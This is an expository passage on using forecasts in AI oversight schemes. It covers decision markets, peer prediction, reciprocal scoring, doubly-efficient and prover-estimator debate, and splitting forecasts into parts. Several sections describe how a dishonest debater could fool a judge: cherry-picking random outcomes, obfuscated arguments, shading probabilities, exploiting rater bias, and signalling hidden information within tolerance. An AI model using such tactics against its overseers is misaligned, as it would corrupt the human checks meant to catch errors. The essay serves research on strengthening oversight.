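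Chen and colleagues also study how to avoid the randomness by asking a single expert for a recommendation and tying her pay to the outcome. With suitable payments, she does best by recommending the action that the decision maker would most prefer. But the decision maker then has to trust her recommendation, with no forecasts to examine.

All of this assumes that the experts don't care which action is chosen. In debate they do, since Alice is rewarded when her answer is accepted. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies forecasters who have a stake in the decision. According to Chen and colleagues, its solution is to compensate them for what they lose when the decision goes against them, but its model covers only events that the decision doesn't influence, which excludes the effects of a plan.

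### When the evidence arrives between the forecast and the decision

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight describes another way the prices can go wrong, even if nobody lies. Two coins each have a market. The coin with the higher price when trading closes is flipped, and its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads. Everyone in the other market gets their money back. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Coin A is more likely to land heads, so its price should be higher.

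Suppose a trader expects other people to find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes, and pays 80 cents for a coin B contract. If B always lands heads, the contract's price will rise, the coin will be flipped, and she will gain 20 cents. If B always lands tails, the price will collapse and she will get her 80 cents back. She can't lose at any price below a dollar, so coin B trades above coin A. Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, set up this market, and traders pushed coin B to about 90%.

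In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the arithmetic behind this problem, which he calls decision selection bias. He says it arises when people set prices, then new information comes out, and then someone decides. To avoid this, he would let insiders trade and announce each decision just before making it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* also defends decision markets, on the ground that real choices rarely come with exact odds and a scheduled release of new information. That defense is fair for elections and company strategy.

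It is less reassuring for debate, which by design puts the forecast first, then new information, then the decision. Suppose Alice proposes a plan that has a 59% chance of being sound and otherwise has a fatal flaw that Bob is certain to find. If developers score her forecast only when the plan goes ahead, her best forecast is that it will succeed, because Bob will stop the plan if it is flawed. Her forecast would be right for every plan that went ahead, but it would badly mislead a judge who took it as a reason to approve the plan before hearing from Bob.

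*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further and argues that a market can create the problem without any outside information. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would make the country slightly poorer. But if traders believe that a market approves such extravagance only when the economy is strong, then "welfare if the market approves the bull" is a bet on a strong economy, and its price goes up. That belief can then cause the market to approve the bull. Nobody knows how often this would happen. The paper's empirical support comes from old internal markets at Ford, where employees bet on which car features customers would like and were much too optimistic about the unpopular ones. This evidence is thin, because some of those markets may have been cancelled rather than settled.

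The same essay argues that a little randomness wouldn't help. If the market approves the bull in 90% of the cases where the economy is strong, and a coin flip replaces the market's choice 5% of the time, that share only falls to 88%. This is correct for markets that merely call off bets. The rule of Chen and colleagues avoids the problem, at least in theory, because it weights each score by how unlikely the action was. With a coin flip 5% of the time, an action the market has rejected still goes ahead with probability 2.5%, and its forecasts would count forty times over. Dynomight has a proof that if a market always cancels its bets when the price is too low, no payout formula will make traders bid what they believe, so getting honest forecasts about rejected actions requires taking some of them.

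### Rewarding agreement

Even if there will never be an outcome to check it against, a forecaster's answer can be compared with other people's answers. The simplest version is a computer game in which two players see the same picture and score when they type the same label. Lehmann explains that this rewards players for typing labels they expect others to know, even when they could give a more precise one. For example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that her partner will does better to type "lynx".

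Peer prediction scores a person's report by how well it predicts someone else's. Suppose two reviewers read the same paper and one likes it. She should now think it somewhat more likely that the other will like it too. The editor can work out what her verdict implies about the other reviewer's, and use a proper scoring rule to score that forecast against the other's actual verdict. If everyone else is truthful, she does best to be truthful as well. But reviewers who all reject every paper also predict each other perfectly, and may score higher than they would by reading the papers.

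In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues that Lehmann reviews, paid online workers played a simplified version of the game over many rounds and soon settled on untruthful reports that paid better. A comparison group paid a flat fee was more honest. Lehmann adds that the game was easy to exploit and that telling the truth took no effort, which favours the flat fee. Forecasting a policy takes a lot of effort, which a flat fee doesn't reward.

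Another method, the Bayesian truth serum, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Most experiments on it told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the scoring formula, and participants became more honest. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and regards it as a test of the assurance, which may not be true. These results are a poor guide to training AI systems, which depends on the reward the system actually receives.

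Reciprocal scoring, the method of Karger and colleagues, has the most encouraging evidence. They recruit forecasters with good track records, divide them into separate teams, and reward each for coming close to the other team's median forecast. In their first study, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts on ten tasks whose answers the researchers could check. Those rewarded for matching other forecasters were about as accurate as those scored against the truth, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive to be accurate.

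Lehmann notices that this wasn't quite the proposed method, because the participants had to predict the forecasts of a team of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. They may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth, so that their own best strategy was also to look for the truth. A team predicting its equals has less reason to do so. In the second study, two teams of superforecasters did predict each other's forecasts of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID deaths. Their medians were similar, and they ranked some policies far above others. Karger and colleagues think the ranking stands up well in hindsight, but the true effects are unknown, so we can't conclude from the agreement that the teams were accurate.

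Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, all run a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. Once they agree, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. The bad solutions are ruled out if Anna always does the modelling and the others know that someone in the group does, but then the method relies on a person who would have done the work anyway.

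Private knowledge is a more serious difficulty for supervising AI. A forecaster rewarded for matching another team's forecast does better to ignore an untranslated article that the other team has missed. Karger and colleagues answer that in a team of 50, if each member has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about half a percent. This answer works for articles, but debate and amplification are meant for systems that know things no person on either team could find out. A system rewarded for matching human forecasts would have to leave those things out. Two copies of the same AI system could share the knowledge, but they would also share mistakes, and a reward for agreement would reinforce both.

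In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range risks, where the alternative is usually no scoring. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for unverifiable answers, calls the evidence for them "sparse and weak", and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

He also points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only a small chance that anyone will apply it. Researchers who want honest forecasts of whether ten studies will replicate need to replicate only one, as long as the forecasters don't know which. A supervisor could do the same with plans by collecting forecasts on hundreds of steps and running trials of a few chosen at random. The city could try its texts on a few thousand patients in September, and an AI system that had also made forecasts about clinic hours and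 pharmacy stock would have to make all of them carefully. Honest forecasts can still be wrong, and the method needs a real chance of a trial for every step, which nobody can offer for Christiano and colleagues' example of a country's economic policy.

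## Do the guarantees proved for debate survive when the smallest claims are probabilities?

The theorems behind debate are easiest to prove for computations in which each step has exactly one correct result. For example, a pointer in a list leads to one item, and a number is either prime or not. But an action in the world can have several possible outcomes, and Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018 that this breaks one of their protocols.

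That protocol uses the halving from the prime-counting example to simulate a process with a very large number of steps. Alice states the process's final and halfway states instead of counts, and the judge checks the single step that remains in dispute.

Suppose Alice defends the city's flu texts by simulating vaccinations day by day from 1 October to 31 December. For simplicity, assume the number of shots each day is equally likely to be above or below normal for the date. Alice reports a run in which all 92 days are above normal. Bob disputes one half of the run, then half of that, until the judge is looking at a single day in November when more people than usual got a shot. The judge finds nothing wrong, since such a day happens half the time. But the chance of 92 in a row is about 2 in 10²⁸. Alice chose the outcomes instead of drawing them at random, and the judge can't detect this from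 any single day.

Irving and colleagues found no repair they trusted. The debaters could fix the random numbers in advance, so each step again has one correct result. Alice would then have to work out where those particular numbers lead, which is much harder than knowing what usually happens, and Irving and colleagues doubt a real system could learn to do it. Bob could look for a statistic that exposes the lie, such as the number of above-average days, but they don't think one always exists. He could also present a second run, just as plausible at each step, in which the texts achieve nothing. That would suggest that single runs can't settle the question, but a dishonest Bob could do the same to a typical run.

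### Tossing the coin together

In a later protocol, Alice no longer chooses the noise. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe a computation as a list of instructions in ordinary language, which a machine *M* carries out in *T* steps. Some steps query an oracle, which represents human judgment as well as search results, sensor readings and other "responses from nature". "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation and the judge needs much less.

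If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the debate is short. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step with at most one query to the oracle.

If the oracle's answers vary, Alice claims that *M* says yes with probability at least 2/3, and the debate goes through the steps in order:

1. Alice states the probability that the result of this step is yes, given the results so far.
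2. Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 make 0.3.
3. If the sum is no larger than Alice's probability, the result of the step is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. Bob may stop the debate and object to Alice's probability.
5. If he does, the judge puts that step to the oracle many times. Bob wins if the share of yes answers differs from Alice's probability by more than a small tolerance, and otherwise Alice wins.
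6. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step is the verdict.

The sum in step 2 is random as long as either number is, so neither debater can control it. Alice can no longer pick 92 good days. She would have to overstate how likely good days are, and Bob can dispute that at any step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice's claim is true and she plays honestly, she wins at least 3/5 of the time against any opponent. If *M* would output yes at most 1/3 of the time and Bob plays honestly, Alice wins at most 2/5 of the time. Repeating the debate widens the gap. A side that wins 60% of single debates will win the majority of 101 debates about 98% of the time.

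The theorem needs one more condition, because the judge can't detect very small errors. Alice could shade her probability slightly at every step, and over a long computation the errors could add up to a different verdict. The condition limits how much they can add up. The machine *M* is *K*-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′,

|P(*M* says yes with O) − P(*M* says yes with O′)| < *K* × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

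for every input. In words, if no answer's probability changes by more than some amount, the verdict's probability changes by less than *K* times that amount. If the verdict is simply the answer to one question, *K* is essentially 1. If a plan succeeds only when all of its 100 steps do, *K* can be as high as 100.

### Twenty million answers to one question

The size of *K* determines how many answers the judge has to collect when Bob objects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set *d* = 150*K* and have the judge take

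*r* = 192 × *d*² × log 100

samples of the disputed step. The proof uses the natural logarithm, which makes log 100 about 4.6. For *K* = 1 the judge therefore needs 192 × 150² × 4.6, or about 20 million answers to the same question.

| *K* | *d* | Answers to one disputed question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 20 million |
| 10 | 1,500 | 2 billion |
| 100 | 15,000 | 200 billion |

The number is so large because the judge has to notice errors in Alice's probability as small as 1/600, about a sixth of a percentage point, at *K* = 1.

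Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose constants that make the proof come out cleanly, so these figures are not estimates of how many samples a real system would need. They mention that the version they checked by computer has different constants. They wanted to show that the number of samples depends on *K* and not on the length of the computation. The proof keeps the combined effect of undetected errors below 1/150, but the same argument with 1/20 still gives the honest side better than even odds and lowers the number of samples to about 354,000. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper bound on sampling error, cuts that by a factor of six, to about 59,000.

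However, if the judge's tolerance is loose enough to accept any probability within a few points of the right one, Alice can choose among many acceptable answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that her choices can then reveal information to the judge about something that isn't under debate, without changing who wins. The amount revealed in each round may be tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest checking for a persistent lean in her answers across several rounds, which means more work for the judge.

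Reading a debate takes little work in comparison. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study how much of a debate's transcript a judge has to read. If a circuit of about a million logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read only 23 bits. That result is for questions with fixed answers, so it doesn't include the work of asking the same question repeatedly.

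### Raters can answer twice, but autumn comes once

How practical the checking is depends on who or what answers the questions. The 2023 paper gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher instructs the system to search for studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and then combine the results statistically. Suppose Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, so the judge sends the study to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

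This works because the judge can keep asking raters. The judge could even get 59,000 answers if a model trained to imitate the raters supplied most of them. But the 3/4 describes the raters, since the study either has a flaw or doesn't. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct.

That is a sensible definition for some questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues open with an AI system that drafts a contract, and a contract means what a human judge in a court would say it means. What counts as a "clear methodological flaw" also depends partly on what competent readers would call clear. But the number of people in the city who will have had a flu shot by 31 December doesn't depend on what raters think.

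The claim left over from the city's plan is that patients here will respond to the texts as the Walmart patients did. Alice gives it a 30% chance, and Bob objects. If the oracle stands for nature, the judge has to sample nature. Holland and colleagues, who restate the protocol, say explicitly that even repeated queries with the same question get independent answers. For the flu texts, that would take tens of thousands of autumns, all starting from the same city with the same patients and vaccine supply, but the city has only one autumn, and it comes after the decision.

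The department can test some of the plan's other claims many times. If Bob doubts that the messaging company will deliver the texts within a day, the department can send test messages. At a cent each, 59,000 would cost $590. They would not be fully independent, since a network failure could stop them all at once, but the department could spread them over several weeks.

The judge can only poll people on how patients will respond. Suppose 70% of raters expect the texts to work as well as they did at Walmart, while the true chance is 30%. If Alice says 30%, Bob objects, the poll returns 70%, and she loses. If she says 70%, an objection would fail. The protocol has worked as designed, and the theorem still holds. But it guarantees only that the debate reaches the verdict *M* would reach with these raters as its oracle, so the verdict rests on their opinion, not the true chance. Polling more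 raters would measure that opinion more precisely without moving it toward 30%.

Polling also distorts forecasts in a way that doesn't affect a question about a flawed study. The oracle answers yes or no, so if every rater thinks the texts have a 60% chance of working, every rater says yes when asked whether the texts will work, and the poll result is 100%. The judge could avoid this by asking each rater for a probability and tossing a coin weighted accordingly. The share of yes answers would then approach the raters' average forecast, which is a probability but still only reflects their opinions.

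UK AISI points out that a protocol has to ask different questions to get around a systematic error like this one. The 2023 paper lists oracles that are wrong on some questions as an open problem. It isn't obvious what the different questions would be for a forecast, since the judge would still have to make a forecast after asking about the past and present.

### When nobody can find the flaw

The 2023 protocol also requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge, a limitation that led to a newer protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their paper on prover-estimator debate that, for a large change to a codebase, she would have to document every piece of the code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate avoids this by expanding only the part in dispute, but it suffers from the obfuscated arguments problem.

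The standard illustration uses a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but to say which, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Whatever range he picks, Alice divides it again. Bob will probably end up disputing a range that has no factors, and lose.

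In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, makes an argument, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. Bob no longer has to find the error.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
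4. A program works out how likely the original claim would be if Bob's new probabilities were right. The gap between this and his first probability sets the payment. Alice receives it if she named the right direction and pays it if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice chooses one of the subclaims, and they go through steps 2 to 4 again with that as the claim.
6. In the last round a human judge rules on the claim directly, and that ruling takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

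For example, if Bob says 0.3 for a claim and then gives its subclaims probabilities that together imply 0.6, Alice earns 0.3 if she said "too low" and loses 0.3 if she said "too high". The stakes rise each round, so being right in a later round outweighs anything lost earlier.

The trick with the ten ranges now gains Alice little, because Bob's errors are small. Suppose exactly one subclaim in ten is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. He must be able to add this, because ten independent 90% chances would imply a 35% chance that the whole argument is right, and he knows it is wrong. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she repeats the trick, he is off by about 0.01.

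Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that against any strategy of Alice's, Bob can find probabilities that she can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. He needs only a modest multiple of her computation as long as she splits each claim into a few subclaims. The computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims, so ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a billion.

### Arguments that hang by a thread

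Alice also needs protection from a dishonest Bob, who could defeat her honest argument by slightly lowering the probability of each subclaim, without being far wrong about any of them. The protocol therefore guarantees her a win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts don't change the conclusion much.

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε when random errors make the answer to each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε. This bound must hold however the errors are correlated across subclaims. Lower values of ρ are better.

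Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. At least ten of the 40 must be wrong for the majority to disappear. Overturning ten at random makes each of the 40 wrong with probability 1/4 and always removes the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, overturning any one of them is enough, so ρ is 50. If a plan works only when all ten of its steps do, it always fails when one randomly chosen step fails, so ρ is 10.

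In an argument with *d* levels of subclaims, the factor ρ applies at every level, so developers have to run on the order of ρ*ᵈ* debates before training gets a useful signal.

| Argument at each level | Parts | ρ | Debates for three levels, ρ³ | Leaves in the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 60 studies agree | 60 | 4 | 64 | 216,000 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | 99 | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
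| All ten steps must work | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The table leaves out constant factors, and 60 subclaims would be far too many for Bob in the protocol above. An argument that needs every part to hold gains nothing from debate, since looking at every leaf would take about as much work. Barnes, who first reported the obfuscated arguments problem, made the same point in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, which summarizes the original version. She wrote that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct.

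That original version had a mistake in its main theorem, which the corrected paper of July 2026 acknowledges. The first definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who then joined the paper, found the error and replaced this with the probability of each subclaim on its own, as above. The new definition covers the case where several subclaims are wrong together, which matters for plans because their steps often fail for the same reason. One bad assumption about how patients feel about vaccines would spoil the forecasts of who reads the texts, who books an appointment and who turns up.

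Li and colleagues have since simplified the protocol. In their version, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by a formula. In the example with 40 of 60 studies, if Alice is lying and there is no majority, at least ten of her 40 supporting studies must be wrong, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of picking one. Honest play is now the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question instead of on average. They also prove that no protocol can need substantially fewer debates on such an argument if it uses human judgment only by querying it. They conclude that further progress requires assumptions about how people judge.

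### What the estimator can do with a forecast

Prover-estimator debate seems at first to suit forecasts well. In an ordinary debate about the flu texts, a debater has to assert that they will or won't work. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can say 60%, and Alice has to commit to whether that is too high or too low. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack weak evidence only if the other side has overstated it. The newer protocol builds that suggestion into the debaters' rewards.

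It also catches forecasts that contradict one another. If Bob gives the plan a 90% chance of success and then gives its parts probabilities that imply 50%, Alice can collect the difference at once. The check is arithmetic, so nobody has to wait for January. But it would miss a set of forecasts that are consistent with each other and all too high.

The stability requirement could also be useful, because it pushes Alice toward plans with backups. A plan to text patients, phone those who don't respond and open a clinic on Saturdays can still work if one part fails, so it can also survive a bad forecast about one part. But an honest Alice may lose if her only plan needs ten things to go right, even if all ten would have. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because their protocol can't distinguish a sound argument of that kind from an unsound one.

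Brown-Cohen and Irving prove, using a majority vote, that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. If five independent pieces of evidence are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five derive from the same source, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent. Judging independence is a serious obstacle for forecasts about a plan. Five predictions about the city's texts might all come from the Walmart trial, and all five concern the same flu season. Bowkis and colleagues think debate in general has no good way to combine correlated evidence, and worry that it could turn correct pieces of research into an overconfident overall assessment.

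Two of the theorem's assumptions fail for a real forecast. One is that Alice knows the correct answer to every subclaim that could come up, which the theorem needs to guarantee that she wins when she is honest. If the texts have a 60% chance of raising uptake by two points, even a perfect forecaster who has to say whether they will is wrong 40% of the time. More skill or computing power wouldn't help her, because the answer doesn't exist yet. The other half of the theorem, which keeps a dishonest Alice from gaining on average, doesn't need this assumption. So the protocol may still discourage bad arguments for a plan, but it no longer guarantees that a good plan will get through.

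The other difficulty is in the last round, where the judge rules yes or no and the payment is the difference between that ruling, counted as 1 or 0, and Bob's probability. When the claim is that a production system runs a certain version of a library, the judge can look it up. When the claim is that the patients will respond to the texts, the judge has to rule before anyone knows, so Bob does best to predict the ruling. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that they will respond but is sure that the judge will say yes, his most profitable probability is close to 1.

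In a comment on the summary, Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people are systematically biased, for instance if they find claims with a positive tone more probable. Bob could try to predict the biased answers, but they need not be consistent with each other, and Alice decides how to split the claim. Suppose she can support the city's plan either by comparing it with past trials or by describing how a typical patient will react. If the judges' answers imply 40% on the first route and 70% on the second, Alice can challenge any probability Bob gives at the start. If he says 55%, she can say "too high" and take the first route, or "too low" and take the second. Irving replied that systematic bias is a big issue because it can spoil the full argument that debate abbreviates.

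The last round would suit forecasts much better if it were settled like a bet, once the outcome is known. Bob names a price, Alice buys or sells, and if the event has a 60% chance, any price other than 0.60 gives her an expected profit. Bob's best price is the true probability, as with a proper scoring rule. Settling the bet takes only one outcome, whereas the judge in the 2023 protocol needs thousands of samples. But the published theorem doesn't cover this version, because it assumes that every leaf has a fixed answer that the oracle will give on request. This version would also bring back the problem that plans nobody carries out have no outcome to settle on.

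## Does splitting a forecast into smaller forecasts make it more accurate?

Debate and amplification depend on small questions being easier to judge than large ones. Even if this is true of forecasts, someone has to combine the small forecasts, and errors too small to notice individually can add up to a large error in the combined forecast.

Suppose the city's flu campaign has 20 steps, from exporting the list of patients to restocking the pharmacies, and a judge gives each a 95% chance of success. If the plan needs every step and the steps are independent, its chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If every estimate is two points too high, the plan's actual chance is 23%, and if every estimate is two points too low, it is 54%.

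| Judge's figure for every step | Implied chance that the plan works |
|---|---|
| 97% | 54% |
| 95% (correct) | 36% |
| 93% | 23% |

A judge who gives each step a 97% chance expects the campaign to work, while one who gives each step 93% puts the campaign's chance below one in four, though both are within two points of the true 95%. Scoring their forecasts for each step would hardly correct them, because under the Brier score a two-point error adds only 0.02², or 0.0004, to the expected penalty on each step. The Lipschitz condition in the theory of debate limits how much such small errors can grow, but a plan that needs all its steps is a bad case for it.

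Errors in different directions mostly cancel. If the judge says 97% for ten of the steps and 93% for the other ten, the product is 35.7%, almost exactly right. If each error is randomly up or down, the estimate is typically off by three or four percentage points. But a judge who trusts the health department too much will probably give most of its steps too high a probability, and a single model that imitates judges will carry the same bias into every forecast. Asking several models may not help much either. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites work showing that forecasts from the strongest models can be highly correlated.

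Splitting does protect against one common mistake, which is averaging the probabilities of a scenario's parts when they should be multiplied. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a guide for intelligence analysts, gives the example of a scenario made of three events that each have a 70% chance. The scenario has a 34% chance, and a fourth such event lowers it to 24%. Many people take a rough average and say 70%, so a plausible extra detail can make a story seem more likely even though it makes the story less likely. Judges avoid this mistake if they estimate only the parts and a program multiplies their estimates.

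### Steps that fail together

The program should multiply these numbers only if the steps are independent. If the steps share a cause of failure, the product can be badly wrong even if every individual forecast is right.

Suppose there is a 4% chance of a vaccine scare that would ruin all 20 steps of the campaign. Each step still has a 95% chance overall, so its chance of success without a scare is 0.95/0.96, or about 0.9896. The plan then works with probability 0.96 × 0.9896²⁰, or about 78%. The table shows how this probability changes with the size of the shared risk.

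| Chance of a shared failure | Chance that each step works | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 36% |
| 2% | 95% | 53% |
| 4% | 95% | 78% |
| 5% | 95% | 95% |

A judge who looks at each step alone will correctly say 95% every time and cannot tell the rows apart. The solution is to ask how likely each step is to work *given that the earlier ones did*. With the 4% scare, the right answers are 95% for the first step and 99% for each of the others, and their product is 78%. In a set-up like Ought's, where each person sees only one question, the question has to include that condition.

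Forecasters can easily lose track of what a smaller forecast is conditional on. The guide for analysts says that an event with a 5% chance in the coming month may have a 60% chance over a year, "5 percent per month for 12 months". That is right if each month's 5% is the chance, as seen from today, that the event will happen in that month. If it is the chance that the event will happen in that month given that it hasn't happened already, the figure for the year is 46%.

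When failures are linked, multiplying the separate probabilities makes a chain of necessary steps look too risky and a set of backups look too safe. Suppose the city texts its patients, phones those who don't respond and opens a clinic on Saturdays, and each method has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If half of each method's risk comes from a vaccine shortage that would stop all of them, the chance is at least 5%, or 50 times as high. Prover-estimator debate rewards arguments with backups, so a judge there would often see this mistake.

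### Large numbers and late projects

Some of the best evidence for splitting concerns quantities, such as how many flu shots a country's pharmacies give in a year. Few people have a good sense of that number, but they may have some idea of the number of pharmacies, the shots each gives in a day and the length of the season, and they can multiply the three.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected splitting an estimate to help only when the target quantity was both extreme and uncertain. They first reviewed two published studies, in which splitting had improved accuracy on the nine problems that met both conditions but not on the six that didn't. In their new experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but it often made other estimates worse. That makes sense if people already know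 the whole quantity fairly well, since each part they have to guess adds a new error.

In a later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor distinguishes multiplying parts from adding up segments and warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. Overestimating three segments by 20% each makes their sum 20% too high, while overestimating three factors by 20% each makes their product 73% too high. If one factor is 20% too high and another is 20% too low, their product is only 4% too low.

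If a project's steps come one after another, the time it takes is the sum of the times for each step. People usually underestimate this total. *Backward planning* describes the planning fallacy as underestimating how long a task will take while knowing that similar tasks took longer. In *If you don't want to be late, enumerate* (2004), the psychologists Kruger and Evans proposed splitting the task into steps as a remedy. Their result, as Moher summarises it in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, was that people gave longer estimates when a task was laid out step by step, and the planning fallacy shrank. This is probably because people forget steps. An official estimating when a flu campaign can start may think of writing the message and sending it, and remember the legal review only when she lists the steps.

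Later evidence is mixed. In *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, Huang (2021) surveyed online workers after randomly assigning half the groups to unpack a to-do list, and did not find that unpacking reduced the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened time estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance (aleatory uncertainty) and not from a lack of knowledge, but had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were more accurate. Lengthening an estimate will improve it if it was too short but worsen it if it was already about right.

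### Splitting a question that won't resolve for decades

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried splitting on a much harder kind of question. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had experts draw up simplified networks of forecasting questions, in which the answer to one would change their forecast of another. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters, according to a series of the same name on the public forecasting site Metaculus (2024). The study's "ultimate question" was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The series also includes the four nearer-term questions that proved most informative about it in the study.

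The forecasts are linked by the same formula that splits a step of a plan. If someone gives an early warning sign a 20% chance, and gives the catastrophe a 10% chance if the sign appears and 2.5% if it doesn't, her overall figure should be

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 4%

If she has said 1%, at least one of her estimates has to change. Once it is clear whether the sign has appeared, she already has a new forecast, which others can compare with what she said before.

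This is a good way to find out what a disagreement depends on, and it produces some forecasts that resolve within a few years, but it doesn't show that the 4% is accurate. The forecast of the warning sign can be scored, but the 10% and the 2.5%, the linking claims of this tree, concern the same distant event as the original question, so nobody will be able to score them until 2100, if then.

### Language models that split questions

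Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested splitting on AI models in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They used AI agents to write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 about events due by the end of that year, including regulatory decisions, court cases and diplomacy. About 29% resolved yes, so a forecaster who always said 29% would have had a Brier score of about 0.21 (lower is better). On a subset of the questions, a forecasting agent scored 0.132 when it split them into subquestions and 0.141 when it did not. For comparison, the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of the time, differed by 0.015 on the full set.

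The improvement is significant, but its cause isn't clear. Bosse and colleagues describe the splitting as additional research effort, and an agent that looks into several subquestions may learn more than one that looks into a single question. More reading might have improved the forecasts as much without any splitting.

*CHAIN* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of structure from the effect of more computation. CHAIN forecasts by inference over a structure of causes and times, using about as many language model calls as five direct forecasts. The paper compares the two on eight datasets with an older model, DeepSeek-V3.

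| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct forecast | 0.235 | 15.2 points | 60% |
| Average of five direct forecasts | 0.231 | 14.9 points | 61% |
| CHAIN | 0.199 | 8.1 points | 70% |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Making four extra direct forecasts barely helped, so effort alone doesn't explain CHAIN's advantage. But a forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, so the direct forecasts were weak, with much room for improvement.

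Simply telling a model to split the question does much less. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared dozens of prompts with a plain one. Asking the model to break the event into parts worsened its Brier score by 0.007, and asking for a Fermi estimate, a rough answer built from guessed quantities, worsened it by 0.008. Splitting the time period improved the score by 0.008, and asking for the base rate first improved it by 0.011. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the prompts probably changed little.

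In that test the model had to split the question and recombine the parts by itself. *LEAP* (2026) observes that even recent systems which use decomposition still leave the final forecast to the language model. LEAP has the model assess a fixed set of evidence and then computes the answer. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) does something similar with the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

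The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. The model records a starting probability and one update for each factor, and a fixed rule combines them, so a person can see which number changed the forecast.

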